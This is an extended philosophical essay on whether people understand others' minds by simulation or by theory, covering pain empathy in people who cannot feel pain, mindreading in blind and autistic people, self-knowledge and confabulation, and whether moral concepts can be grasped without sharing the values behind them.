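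The patients recognized that other people were in pain but could greatly underestimate how bad it was when they had only the injury to go by. Their normal ratings of situations described in words suggest that they knew in general how much particular injuries hurt, which counts against the explanation a theory-theorist might give, that they had never learned this. Perhaps other people wince when they see a door close on someone's fingers and use the wince to judge how much it hurts, whereas the patients have to remember to apply what they know. This would also explain why patients who scored higher on a test of emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, while the controls showed no such relation.

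In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned patients who cannot feel pain while they watched others in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review article on empathy in doctors, reports that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex became active in both patients and controls. Many researchers had taken activity in these regions as a sign that an observer was sharing someone's pain, but these patients had no pain of their own to reproduce. According to the British Psychological Society, empathy scores correlated with activity in regions people use to take another's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger's team suggested that this was how the patients compensated for sensations they could not simulate. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, pain researcher Marco Loggia asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone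 can understand the pain of a dog's injured tail. He thinks the answer may involve the same regions.

The scans are hard to interpret because activity in the insula and cingulate cortex may not indicate pain. Cocks, in *hard to ignore*, quotes a study in which people who cannot feel pain showed normal activity in the usual pain regions when given a stimulus that would hurt anyone else. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala but could still suffer from pain. Activity in these regions therefore does not show that an observer is reproducing someone else's pain.

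Experimenters can test causes more directly by changing the observer's own state. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave some of their 102 participants a placebo described as a painkiller. These participants felt less pain from electric shocks, and they also gave lower ratings when they watched someone else receive shocks. In a second experiment with 50 people, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed both effects. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* cites experiments showing an influence in the other direction, in which people felt more pain themselves while watching someone else suffer.

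This experiment is better evidence for simulation than brain scans are, because changing people's own pain also changed how they judged another person's. But the placebo may have made participants calmer in general, so that they took all pain less seriously. The experiment also doesn't show that felt and observed pain are the same in the brain. In 2016 Anjali Krishnan and colleagues found one pattern of brain activity that predicted how much pain people felt and another that predicted how they responded to pictures of other people's injuries. Neither pattern predicted the other kind of pain better than chance.

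The two studies are compatible, because separate processes can affect each other. A dulled sense of pain could lower someone's estimate of another person's pain even if she doesn't rely on her own sense of pain to recognize it. Together with the results from Danziger's patients, the studies suggest that people use their own feelings to judge how strong another person's pain is, particularly when that person shows no sign of it, but need those feelings much less to recognize that the person is in pain.

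### Other people's beliefs and other people's sight

Beliefs are different, because there is no facial expression for believing that a shop is shut. Scanning studies have found several brain regions that become active when people think about what others believe, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain. The right temporoparietal junction is the most selective, responding strongly to stories about a character's thoughts but only weakly to stories about her appearance, background or hunger.

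Brain damage can impair this ability in different ways. Dana Samson and her colleagues showed this with a version of the false-belief task in which a neighbor watches through a window as someone puts a passport in a pizza box. While the neighbor is away, that person replaces the passport with scissors and closes the box. The neighbor returns and looks at it. A patient called WBA, who had damage to the left frontal lobe, nearly always said that the neighbor would expect scissors. He had trouble setting aside his own knowledge, but he could attribute false beliefs well in tasks where he did not know the truth. PF, a patient with damage near the left temporoparietal junction, mostly said "pizza", which was neither what the neighbor believed nor what was in the box.

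Both patients could report what was really in the box. Saxe concludes that the region damaged in PF is necessary for attributing beliefs but not for having them, and therefore isn't a mechanism people reuse. A simulationist can accept this, because on Goldman's model a separate stage of judgment follows simulation, and damage to that stage would spare a person's own beliefs. Saxe replies that nobody has shown that the judgment gets its input from a simulation. To show this, researchers would have to get someone to form a belief and then attribute the same belief to another person, and check whether both use the same mechanism. In 2009 she knew of no such experiment. Many studies that seemed relevant had compared attributing a state to oneself with attributing it to others, rather than having a state with attributing it.

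People blind from birth allow a more direct test, since they have never formed a belief by seeing. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned blind and sighted adults as they listened to stories about characters who learned something by sight or by hearing. The same brain regions responded in both groups, and they responded similarly to beliefs based on seeing and to other beliefs.

Equal activity could hide a difference, so Koster-Hale and colleagues reanalyzed the data from nine of the blind adults and 13 sighted ones, looking at the pattern of activity within each region instead of its overall level. In the stories, a character might recognize someone's handwriting or footsteps. In the right temporoparietal junction, stories about seeing produced a different pattern from stories about hearing, and the difference was as clear in the blind group as in the sighted one. Blind and sighted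 participants also gave similar ratings of how good or bad the characters felt.

These groups were small, and the ratings did not require much understanding of vision. A later meta-analysis, *Social cognition in the blind brain*, found no brain region that blind and sighted people both consistently used when representing others. The behavioral evidence is more convincing than the scans. Even young blind children know that people can see things from a distance and can't see them in the dark, and blind adults know the difference between peering, gazing and gawking.

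Blind children take longer to understand false beliefs. Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, describe an experiment that used no pictures. Children heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending, then said what a friend who had not heard this version would expect. On tasks of this kind, sighted children passed reliably at about five and blind children at nearly seven. Richardson and colleagues themselves scanned 17 blind and 114 sighted children and teenagers, and found similar but weaker brain responses in the blind group. Among the participants who also answered questions about stories, the blind group did slightly worse.

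*Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger study in China, found that sighted children reached full marks on a set of false-belief tasks by age 8 and visually impaired children by age 11. Children with better verbal ability did better. Some studies find no delay, but some of these included many children with partial sight.

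Blind children are late to understand beliefs, and both theories can explain why. A simulationist might say that they cannot use their own experience of seeing. A theory-theorist could reply that they have less evidence from which to build a theory, because they cannot watch faces or follow other people's gaze. But deaf children whose parents don't know sign language are also late to understand beliefs, although they can see. Blind people catch up by adulthood, while deaf adults who have never had full access to a language still have difficulty. Language therefore seems to matter more than sight, and people seem to learn much of what they know about minds from conversation, as theory-theory would lead us to expect.

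None of these tasks required blind people to know what seeing is like. A woman blind from birth can work out that a driver did not see a cyclist, and why, without being able to imagine the driver's view of the road. She can understand him as well as anyone if understanding means knowing what he saw, what he believed as a result and what he will do next, but not fully if it means having an experience like his.

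### Whether similar minds read each other better

Simulation should work best between people who are alike. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, made the related argument that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world differently. Psychologists had long described autistic people as poor at understanding others, but Milton called the difficulty a "double empathy problem" because he saw it as mutual.

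There is good evidence that non-autistic people can have trouble reading autistic people's mental states. In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to events such as hearing a joke. Viewers who tried to work out from the films what had happened were less accurate overall when the person filmed was autistic. The same year, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to move two triangles to portray mental states. Non-autistic viewers had more trouble interpreting the animations made by autistic people.

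In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues reported a test of double empathy, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding the other. They put 72 adults in chains of eight, and each person passed on a story to the next. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. This became some of the best-known evidence for double empathy, but in 2025 the same group published a larger test with 311 people and found no significant difference between mixed and unmixed chains in how much information they passed on.

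The larger study should count for more. It weakens the claim that people communicate better with others of their own kind, though retelling a story requires little insight into what the listener thinks or feels. Sheppard's and Edey's experiments come closer to testing mindreading, and their results still stand.

Even if people were clearly better at reading minds like their own, that would not prove that they simulate. Most non-autistic people have spent their lives mainly among other non-autistic people, so they have had more chance to learn how those people behave. Similarly, a woman who has lived with an autistic brother for years may read him better than a stranger could, without having become more like him. Sharing a condition also doesn't guarantee concern for others who have it. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* links chronic pain to a weaker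 inclination to help others.

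## Whether knowing others depends on knowing oneself

On Goldman's account, Steve's friend has to introspect her simulated decision before she can attribute it to him. Self-knowledge therefore comes first, and people understand others by projecting onto them the kinds of mental state they have already found in themselves.

Knowing oneself may instead depend on knowing others. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) compares four accounts of how mindreading relates to metacognition (here, representing one's own mental states). In three of them, people can introspect their attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Carruthers defends the fourth, in which people learn about their own attitudes by applying mindreading to themselves. Gopnik had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 from her work with children. Nichols and Stich have proposed separate mechanisms for understanding oneself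 and understanding others, and Gordon thinks that people can usually do both without introspecting.

### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, presents his Interpretive Sensory-Access theory, which holds that people get all their knowledge of attitudes, their own and other people's, from a single mindreading faculty. This faculty works only on what the senses and imagination supply. In one's own case that includes one's behavior, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech.

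Suppose Steve's friend silently says to herself, "He'll be home by four." The words might express a belief or a hope, or she might be rehearsing what to tell the guests. According to Carruthers, she has to interpret them, much as she would if she overheard someone else say them, but she does this too quickly to notice. On his account, she knows her own mind better than Steve's because she has more evidence about it, including inner speech that nobody else can hear.

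Carruthers accepts that people are directly aware of their sensations and images, so his account challenges Goldman's model of how people attribute beliefs and decisions more than Goldman's model of how they recognize disgust. His account also allows people to reuse their own decision-making to understand others. An imagined decision might come to mind as a silent "I'll go to the store", which the simulator then interprets. But she would already need some knowledge of minds to interpret it, so she could not have got all of that knowledge by simulating.

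### Being wrong about one's own reasons

Carruthers's main evidence is confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of their own mental states or reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples, including the shoppers who preferred the garment on the right and denied that its position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices with the same everyday theories they apply to others.

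An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows supports this. Students read about a job applicant called Jill and judged her on several qualities. The researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at an interview. When the students said how much each detail had influenced them, their answers were mostly wrong, except about their judgments of her intelligence. But their answers closely matched those of people who had never read about Jill and were only guessing what would influence a reader.

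In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more dramatic example, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 13% of the switches at the time, or about a quarter counting suspicions they mentioned later. When they missed a switch, they explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. In a later experiment, people who saw the same pairs again became more likely to choose the face they had wrongly been told they preferred.

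The psychologist Daryl Bem suggested in 1967 that people learn their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. He used an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who paid students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a tedious task was enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Bem described the experiment to other people and asked them to estimate the ratings, and they also expected higher ratings from the students paid $1. A $20 payment plainly explains why someone would praise a dull task, but a person who does so for $1 may well mean it. Bem argued that the students could have reached their own ratings by the same reasoning, without any special access to their attitudes.

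However, two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Bem's observers might have simulated by imagining being paid $1 and consulting their own reaction. The students also knew how bored they had been, which the observers did not. Bem limited his claim to cases where a person's inner evidence is weak or ambiguous.

Many of the other examples concern the causes of a choice, which even believers in introspection may not expect people to detect. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their own current sensations, evaluations and plans. A defender of Goldman can say that people introspect when they can and otherwise interpret themselves. Carruthers answers that people can't tell which they are doing. In the choice-blindness experiment, participants explained their supposed choices of the switched photographs with about as much confidence and detail as their real choices.

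This shows that feeling sure of one's own mind is poor evidence of direct access to it, but it doesn't rule out such access. For example, a man who invents a reason for preferring one face to another may still know, without interpreting anything, that he wants lunch.

Gopnik's evidence concerns beliefs. In an experiment she ran with Janet Astington, children saw a candy box, said it contained candy, and then found pencils inside. Many three-year-olds said they had thought all along that it contained pencils. They make the same mistake about another child who has not looked inside, and the studies that Wellman and his colleagues pooled show that children do no better on questions about their own false beliefs than on questions about other people's. If children could introspect their beliefs, one might expect them to do better on the questions about their own.

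Goldman can reply that introspection detects present states, whereas the child has to report a past one. Children's errors about themselves also only partly match their errors about others. The three-year-olds in Wimmer's study often denied that another child knew what was in a box, but they almost never made that mistake about themselves.

### Monkeys that bet and autistic people's confidence

Goldman's account allows for two cases that Carruthers's rules out. An animal might be aware of its own mental states but unable to attribute any to others, and a person might lose the ability to read other minds but still know her own.

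Some researchers think macaques are such animals. In one experiment, monkeys picked the longest of several lines and then chose between two symbols, one for a large gain or loss and one for a small gain or loss. They tended to choose the riskier symbol when they had picked the right line, as though they knew how sure they were. Carruthers thinks they didn't need to know this. An easy choice feels good, and good feelings make people, at least, more willing to take risks. So a monkey could bet sensibly just because the large bet seemed attractive, without representing its own confidence.

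Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, tested this idea and the claim about people together in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2020). They asked 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and teenagers to pick the lighter or more densely dotted of two patches. In one task, participants then chose a triangle to win or lose 30 points, or a circle to win or lose 10. In the other, they answered "Are you confident?", with "yes" worth 30 points and "no" worth 10. The payoffs were identical, but only the second task mentioned the participant's own state of mind.

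The researchers scored how well each person's bets or answers to the confidence question separated correct choices from mistakes. On the confidence question, the autistic group averaged 0.88 and the other group averaged 1.36. On the bets, the averages were 0.91 and 1.03. After the researchers adjusted for how well people judged the patches, only the difference on the confidence question was statistically significant.

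This fits Carruthers's account, since people who find it harder to read others also had more trouble judging their own confidence. It also suggests that good betting doesn't require self-awareness, though everyone did the betting task first, so the order may have affected the comparison. The evidence about individuals was weaker. People who judged their own confidence more accurately were slightly better at describing what two animated triangles were thinking, but not at reading mental states from photographs of eyes.

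In a second experiment with 160 non-autistic adults, some participants had to read other minds while they judged the patches: they heard an actor say something like "That's not what I was told" and decided whether the speaker was uneasy or provoked. Their average score on the confidence question was 1.13, compared with 1.76 for people who had no second task. Scores on the bets barely differed. In a third experiment, people heard similar recordings but only had to say whether the speaker was male or female, and this did not significantly reduce their accuracy about their own confidence.

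Nicholson and colleagues conclude that people use the same mental resources to think about themselves and others. The last comparison is weak evidence, though. With the same recordings as before, people who judged the speaker's sex scored 1.14, almost the same as those who judged the speaker's feelings. A difference appeared only after the adjustment, and the data were just 1.4 times as likely if that difference was real as if it was not. The difference may also have arisen because naming a feeling is harder than telling a man from a woman.

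Even if the result is right, it is much stronger evidence against separate mechanisms than against Goldman's model. On his model, people introspect whenever they simulate someone, so reading the speaker's mind would interfere with judging one's own confidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Choosing between Goldman and Carruthers therefore depends on the evidence from autism, which is mixed.

In *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism*, Carpenter and Williams (2022) combined 17 studies with a total of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. The autistic groups were less accurate about their own minds by 0.47 standard deviations on average, a moderate difference. The difference was 0.59 among children and 0.27 among adults, though the margin of error for adults included zero. Autistic people were less accurate at saying whether an answer they had just given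 was right, but there was no overall difference in how well the groups predicted which words they would remember later.

If autistic adults still find other minds hard to read but know their own as well as anyone, they seem to fit Goldman's account, which allows for such people. Carpenter and Williams suggest that these adults may have learned to compensate. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) offers some support for this. In its experiment, autistic adults bet on their own answers as accurately as other adults but took longer. If they took longer because they were working out how confident they ought to be, they were interpreting themselves, as Carruthers says everyone does, but they could have been slower for many other reasons.

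More recent results don't settle the matter. Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, tested 33 autistic people aged 16 to 35 and 33 matched controls on rotating objects in their minds. The autistic group made more mistakes but was better at telling when it had made one. *Dissociation between implicit and explicit gaze perception and their metacognitive representations*, however, reports that people with more autistic traits were worse at judging their own accuracy when they had to report explicitly on someone's gaze. But even participants with fewer autistic traits averaged only 0.54 on the measure used there, where 0.5 is chance.

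These experiments also test the original dispute only indirectly. Most of them test whether people know how likely they are to be right about a patch or a word, and someone could be good at that but poor at knowing what she wants. Autistic people are also not a clear case of lost mindreading. They differ greatly from one another, and some of the difficulty autistic and non-autistic people have in understanding each other is mutual. So the evidence doesn't clearly show the separation Goldman expected, but it can't rule it out either.

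### Looking at the world instead of the mind

On Gordon's view, people can often report their own beliefs without detecting or interpreting anything inside them. If someone asks Steve's friend whether she believes that the store is open, she can consider whether it is open, thinking about opening hours rather than about herself. If she concludes that it is, she can say, "I believe it's open." She has used the ascent routine, which moves from a claim about the world to one about a mind, and which Gordon also describes for other people's beliefs.

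Ascent routines could explain both results with young children. A three-year-old who is asked what she thought was in the candy box may just ask herself what is in it now, and answer "pencils". To get her earlier belief right, she would have to imagine being back in her earlier position. But if someone asks whether she knows what is in a box, she only has to see whether she can say what is in it, a shortcut she can't use for another child.

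Goldman and others object that the method works for belief and little else. Steve can't find out whether he wants a banana by asking whether there is one. He could ask whether a banana would be good for him, but people want many things they think are bad for them. Fear raises the same problem, since someone can be terrified of a spider she knows to be harmless. The method does better with intentions, because a person who asks herself "Shall I go to the store?" and decides to go can then say that she intends to. But she has made a new decision, and the method doesn't help her discover one she had already made. If she forgets why she walked into the kitchen, asking herself what to do next won't tell her.

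Gordon replied in 2007 that an ascent routine can start from any utterance that expresses an attitude, not only from a statement of fact. A child who would otherwise shout "Banana!" can learn to say "I want a banana", and the same desire produces both. This is plausible for strong feelings that people are ready to express, but less so for a faint preference or a resentment they have never put into words. People probably do need to introspect or interpret themselves to recognize those.

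### Another "I"

Gordon also argues that self-projection, the ability to imagine oneself in another's place, is necessary for thinking of anything as having a mind at all. This is a much stronger claim than that people usually understand each other by simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in roughly these steps:

1. To represent something as having a mind, one must represent it as a subject of experience and not as a mere object.
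2. To represent it as a subject is to represent it as another "I".
3. To represent it as another "I" is to represent it as something in whose place one might imagine oneself, however imperfectly.
4. So anyone who could not imagine being in another's place could not represent anything as having a mind.

Gordon claims that thinking of something as having a mind requires thinking of it as a possible target of self-projection. People can imagine being a suspension bridge without believing that bridges have minds, but this fits his claim, because someone who playfully imagines being a bridge is also playfully treating it as if it had a mind. The claim is also consistent with the case of someone blind from birth, who can't imagine a driver's view of the road but can imagine a good deal else about being in his place.

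The second step is easier to doubt because it assumes that a person starts with an idea of herself as "I" and extends it to others. If Carruthers is right, children may first learn to think of other people as having minds and then discover that they have minds themselves. In that case, the idea of a subject would not come from one's own case, and thinking of others as subjects would not obviously require self-projection.

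Even if the argument succeeds, it may have little bearing on prediction. Currie and Ravenscroft suggest judging an ability's importance by what happens when someone lacks it. By this test, self-projection is central to mindreading only if people without it would be significantly worse at mindreading. According to the encyclopedia, simulationists have never explained what would count as significantly worse, and someone without self-projection might get by with a theory of internal states.

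A predictor with a theory of this kind would know that seeing a store puts Steve in one kind of internal state, that running out of bananas puts him in another, and that the two states together make him walk to the store. It could also detect when a state of the first kind doesn't match the facts, and so predict what he will do when he is mistaken. It could have the party ready before he came back without ever thinking of him as someone to whom the world looks a certain way.

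Gordon could say that this predictor knows about the causes of Steve's behavior but doesn't represent his mind. It would lack the thought that it might have been in his position. It might also fail to see that its own states and Steve's are of the same kind, and then it could not use what it knew about one to learn about the other. It could correct this by applying its theory to itself. It would then know its own mind much as Carruthers thinks people know theirs.

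The predictor might still be unable to care about Steve in the way that people can. According to the encyclopedia, representing someone as a subject is also necessary for the more benevolent kind of empathy. The predictor could work out that Steve would be disappointed to find the store shut, and how he would then behave, without considering what the disappointment would be like for him.

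## Whether values can be understood without being shared

A predictor that could foresee Steve's disappointment without caring about it might also foresee his moral judgments without sharing his values. Whether it would understand those values depends on what understanding them involves. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of an older man in China who puts on colorful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would regard this as filial piety, while a foreigner might have no idea why. A foreign visitor who doesn't share the value could still manage some of the following:

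- predicting her hosts' verdicts, for example by expecting them to praise the dancer because they praised another man for doing the same
- extending their concept to new cases, such as a daughter who hides a grave diagnosis from her mother
- grasping why their verdicts seem right to them, which means seeing what makes the dance admirable in their eyes
- being moved by the value, so that she admires the dancer herself or feels she should do more for her own parents

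The visitor can achieve some of these without the others. If her hosts always agree with the local schoolteacher, she could predict their verdicts by asking him, without being able to apply the concept herself. She could also understand why they admire the dance and still find it silly. So we have to ask separately whether each achievement requires a moral sensibility of her own, meaning a tendency to find some things admirable and others shameful or outrageous.

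### Re-enactment and general laws

Philosophers of history had an earlier version of this dispute, mainly about how to understand why people acted as they did. Wilhelm Dilthey held that natural scientists explain events from outside, whereas scholars in the human sciences understand people by re-living the experience expressed in their words and works. R. G. Collingwood, in *The Idea of History* (1946), limited this re-living to thought. A historian reading an edict of the emperor Theodosius has to picture the emperor's situation, consider his alternatives and work through the reasons for his choice. This re-enactment, as Collingwood called it, includes criticizing the emperor's reasoning, so the historian doesn't have to approve of the edict.

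Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that historians need general laws just as natural scientists do. He held that imagining oneself in a historical figure's place can suggest a hypothesis about the figure's motives but cannot justify it. Historians also don't need to do this, since someone who can't imagine being a paranoid ruler might still explain his actions from what psychologists know about paranoia. Hempel and Oppenheim add in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that people can feel strong empathy with someone they completely misjudge.

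Hempel is right about justification, since people often misjudge others by assuming that others are like them. But Collingwood was asking a different question, which is what it is to understand an action. Suppose the visitor discovers a law that her hosts praise anyone who gives up his dignity to please his parents. She can now predict that they will praise the dancer, but she may still not see what they find good about his dancing. Hempel could offer her further laws, perhaps that they believe children owe their parents a debt. Collingwood could reply that she will see why a debt is a reason to dance only if she uses her own sense of what counts as a reason. Neither reply refutes the other. But laws would be enough to predict verdicts, if such laws exist.

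### McDowell's outsider

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to doubt that values can always be understood without being shared. His argument concerns what philosophers now call thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "brave", which describe and evaluate at once. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. To accuse a man of infidelity is to criticize him, but the accusation is mistaken if he never broke any relevant agreement.

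McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval rather than stating facts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the argument in four premises and a conclusion:

1. People apply at least some moral concepts correctly or incorrectly, and are not just venting their feelings.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any concept that people apply in this way picks out a natural kind, which someone could describe without referring to values.
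3. If a concept picks out such a kind, an outsider could in principle learn which things it applies to.
4. There is at least one of these moral concepts that an outsider could not learn to apply, even in principle.
5. So non-cognitivism is false.

The fourth premise matters most here. People call it cruel to beat a dog, mock someone's stammer or keep a frightened patient waiting for test results. These acts have little in common physically. McDowell thinks an outsider who memorized them might still find no pattern that would tell her what else is cruel. Someone who understands cruelty sees why the acts belong together. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if the things it applies to share no pattern that can be described without using values.

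If McDowell is right, the outsider could predict verdicts on acts like those she has already seen judged, but could not extend the concept to new kinds of case. But he has in mind an unusually detached outsider, who neither shares the community's admiration or disgust nor tries to make sense of it. McDowell accepts that someone could apply the concept without sharing the admiration. So even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that extending a concept requires some grasp of why people use it as they do.

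In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no positive argument that moral concepts are shapeless. McDowell points out that moral concepts could lack a pattern even though two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way, but this shows only that shapelessness is possible. Väyrynen adds that if moral concepts are shapeless, many concepts that have nothing to do with values will be too. For instance, all cases of pain may have nothing in common except that they are pain. If so, a concept's shapelessness doesn't show that people need a moral sensibility to learn it.

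McDowell also relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule, which he takes to show that no feature of the world need keep people's use of a concept consistent. Blomberg replies that this would undermine the third premise. If a concept's past uses do not settle its future ones, an outsider could know which natural kind people had applied it to so far and still not know how they would apply it next.

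### Separating the description from the value

Some non-cognitivists try to give the outsider a description she could use. Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare analyzed a judgment such as "That was brave" into two parts. The first describes the act as having certain qualities, and the second expresses approval of it because of them. On this analysis, the outsider needs only the first part.

Hare imagined a hard-bitten person who recognizes the qualities that others call kind but does not value them. Hare thought that if this person heard of someone with very similar qualities, he could predict without difficulty that others would call her kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes what he needs to prove, that kind people share a quality that can be described without using values.

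The phrase "very similar" also doesn't specify which similarities count. Hiding a drunk friend's car keys looks more like theft than like giving him a present, yet many people would call it kind. To predict this, the hard-bitten person has to know which similarities matter to people who value kindness.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn, also a non-cognitivist, rejects the second premise instead. He thinks people can apply a moral concept consistently even if the acts it covers do not form a single kind. They count as consistent if they worry when they react differently to two cases and cannot say how the cases differ. He accepts that an outsider might never master "funny" or "gross", because funny things may have no feature in common. But he thinks we can describe what "cruel" and "courageous" apply to. A courageous person, for example, overcomes difficulties and dangers that would daunt others.

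An outsider with this description could identify most of the people her hosts call courageous. She would have more trouble with a man who robs a bank alone, but her hosts might disagree about him too, so there may be no agreed answer for her to predict. Humor is harder to predict from a description, because most of us would guess whether friends will like a joke partly by whether it amuses us, and it is difficult to think of a description that could replace that reaction. How much an outsider can predict without the relevant sensibility probably depends on the concept.

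### Taking up a viewpoint without holding it

Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept", thought that an insightful observer could learn to anticipate how people use such a concept without sharing their values, but only by grasping its evaluative point in imagination. He later called this the ethnographic stance. *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) describes it as imaginatively inhabiting a perspective without endorsing it.

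Blomberg complains that it is unclear how this differs from accepting the value. A simulation theorist could answer that the observer imagines caring about what her hosts care about, lets her own sensibility respond, and then discards the response, as Frank's colleague discards her imagined desire for a beer. She would need to be able to value something, though not what her hosts value. A theory-theorist could say instead that she works out her hosts' verdicts from what she knows they care about. If she knows that they put a friend's safety above his wishes, she can infer that they will approve of hiding the keys.

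*The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry*, a dissertation by Kidder (2021), argues that understanding other people's mental states, especially their emotions, necessarily involves simulating them. Kidder accepts that people empathize more readily with members of their own group, but thinks they can correct for this by seeking new experiences and listening to people whose experiences they can't have. For example, a white American cannot experience the racism that Black Americans face but can learn from their accounts of it.

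This is good advice on either theory, because first-hand accounts give a simulator better inputs and a theorist better evidence. Kidder's claim that simulation is necessary is harder to accept. Danziger's patients, who could not feel pain, still rated it normally from written descriptions, but not from the sight of an injury alone. Someone who lacked a moral feeling might similarly know what generally outrages people but misjudge how strongly they would react to an unfamiliar insult.

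### Whether there is a pattern to learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral concepts cannot be shapeless, meaning that there must be some pattern in the things they apply to. People learn a concept from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new ones. The best explanation, they argued, is that the examples have something in common that people pick up on, even if it is a long list of alternatives that nobody can state. Without such a pattern, in their view, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" so consistently. They added that people expect moral differences to rest on other differences, so someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide has to explain how the two differ.

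Tsu replies that nobody has produced such a pattern even for an everyday concept like "game". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognize penguins as birds than to recognize robins as birds, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature all birds share. People also rely on assumptions that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". They apply "jade" consistently to jadeite and nephrite, although the two minerals differ in structure and composition.

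These replies weaken the argument that there must be a common feature, but they also help the outsider, who can learn typical cases and exceptions too, just as someone can learn to identify jade without liking it. Tsu thinks a foreigner could watch the dance several times, notice what the performances have in common and still not know why they show filial piety. That is plausible if she sees only dances. If she also hears her hosts discuss hundreds of different acts, it is much less clear why she could never learn which similarities matter to them.

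Her hosts had to learn this too, as children. They may have needed fewer examples, because a child who already hates being hurt has a head start in learning what other people call cruel. An outsider without such feelings might need far more evidence, and training computer programs on people's moral verdicts is one way to find out how much. McDowell's argument does not show that no amount would be enough.

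### Psychopathy and moral judgment

Psychopathy offers a more direct test, because people with this personality disorder tend to have shallow emotions and show little remorse or concern for others. If people need normal moral feelings to know right from wrong, psychopaths should make poor moral judgments.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested 10 psychopaths and 10 other inmates of British high-security hospitals. He used a task that developmental psychologists had designed to see whether children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Participants heard about moral transgressions, such as one child hitting another, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. They said whether each act was wrong, how serious it was and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would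 not.

Unlike the controls, the psychopaths did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They treated talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a breach of convention. He suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the controls did when they explained why an act was wrong.

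Blair mostly asked participants for their own judgments. Only his question about reasons came close to testing whether they understood why hitting seems wrong to other people, and someone might know that hitting hurts the victim without thinking to say so. If the psychopaths were also trying to impress Blair, their answers are little evidence of what they could distinguish.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this problem in 2012. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts, told them how many of the acts people considered wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out those acts, so that prisoners could no longer look good by calling everything wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of the score and IQ did.

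This version mainly measures whether people can predict others' verdicts, since a prisoner could succeed by knowing what most people think. Because the transgressions were familiar, it provides little evidence of whether prisoners can extend a concept to new cases. It also does not test whether they understood why the acts seemed wrong to others, or cared that the acts were wrong.

In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser used harder cases, giving 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men moral dilemmas in which harming someone would produce a better result overall. All three groups considered it less acceptable to cause harm through physical contact than in a less personal way, and the psychopaths' judgments followed the same pattern as the other two groups'.

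The dilemmas tested whether participants would reach ordinary verdicts in unusual situations. Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing whether participants could extend a concept, although 14 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Cima and her colleagues titled their paper *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, but they measured only the verdicts. The evidence that psychopaths do not care comes from their behavior and the traits that define the disorder.

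Psychopaths' behavior is ambiguous too. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, cites research showing that they have serious problems with attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. These problems may partly explain why they harm others, so their crimes do not prove that they are unmoved by moral considerations.

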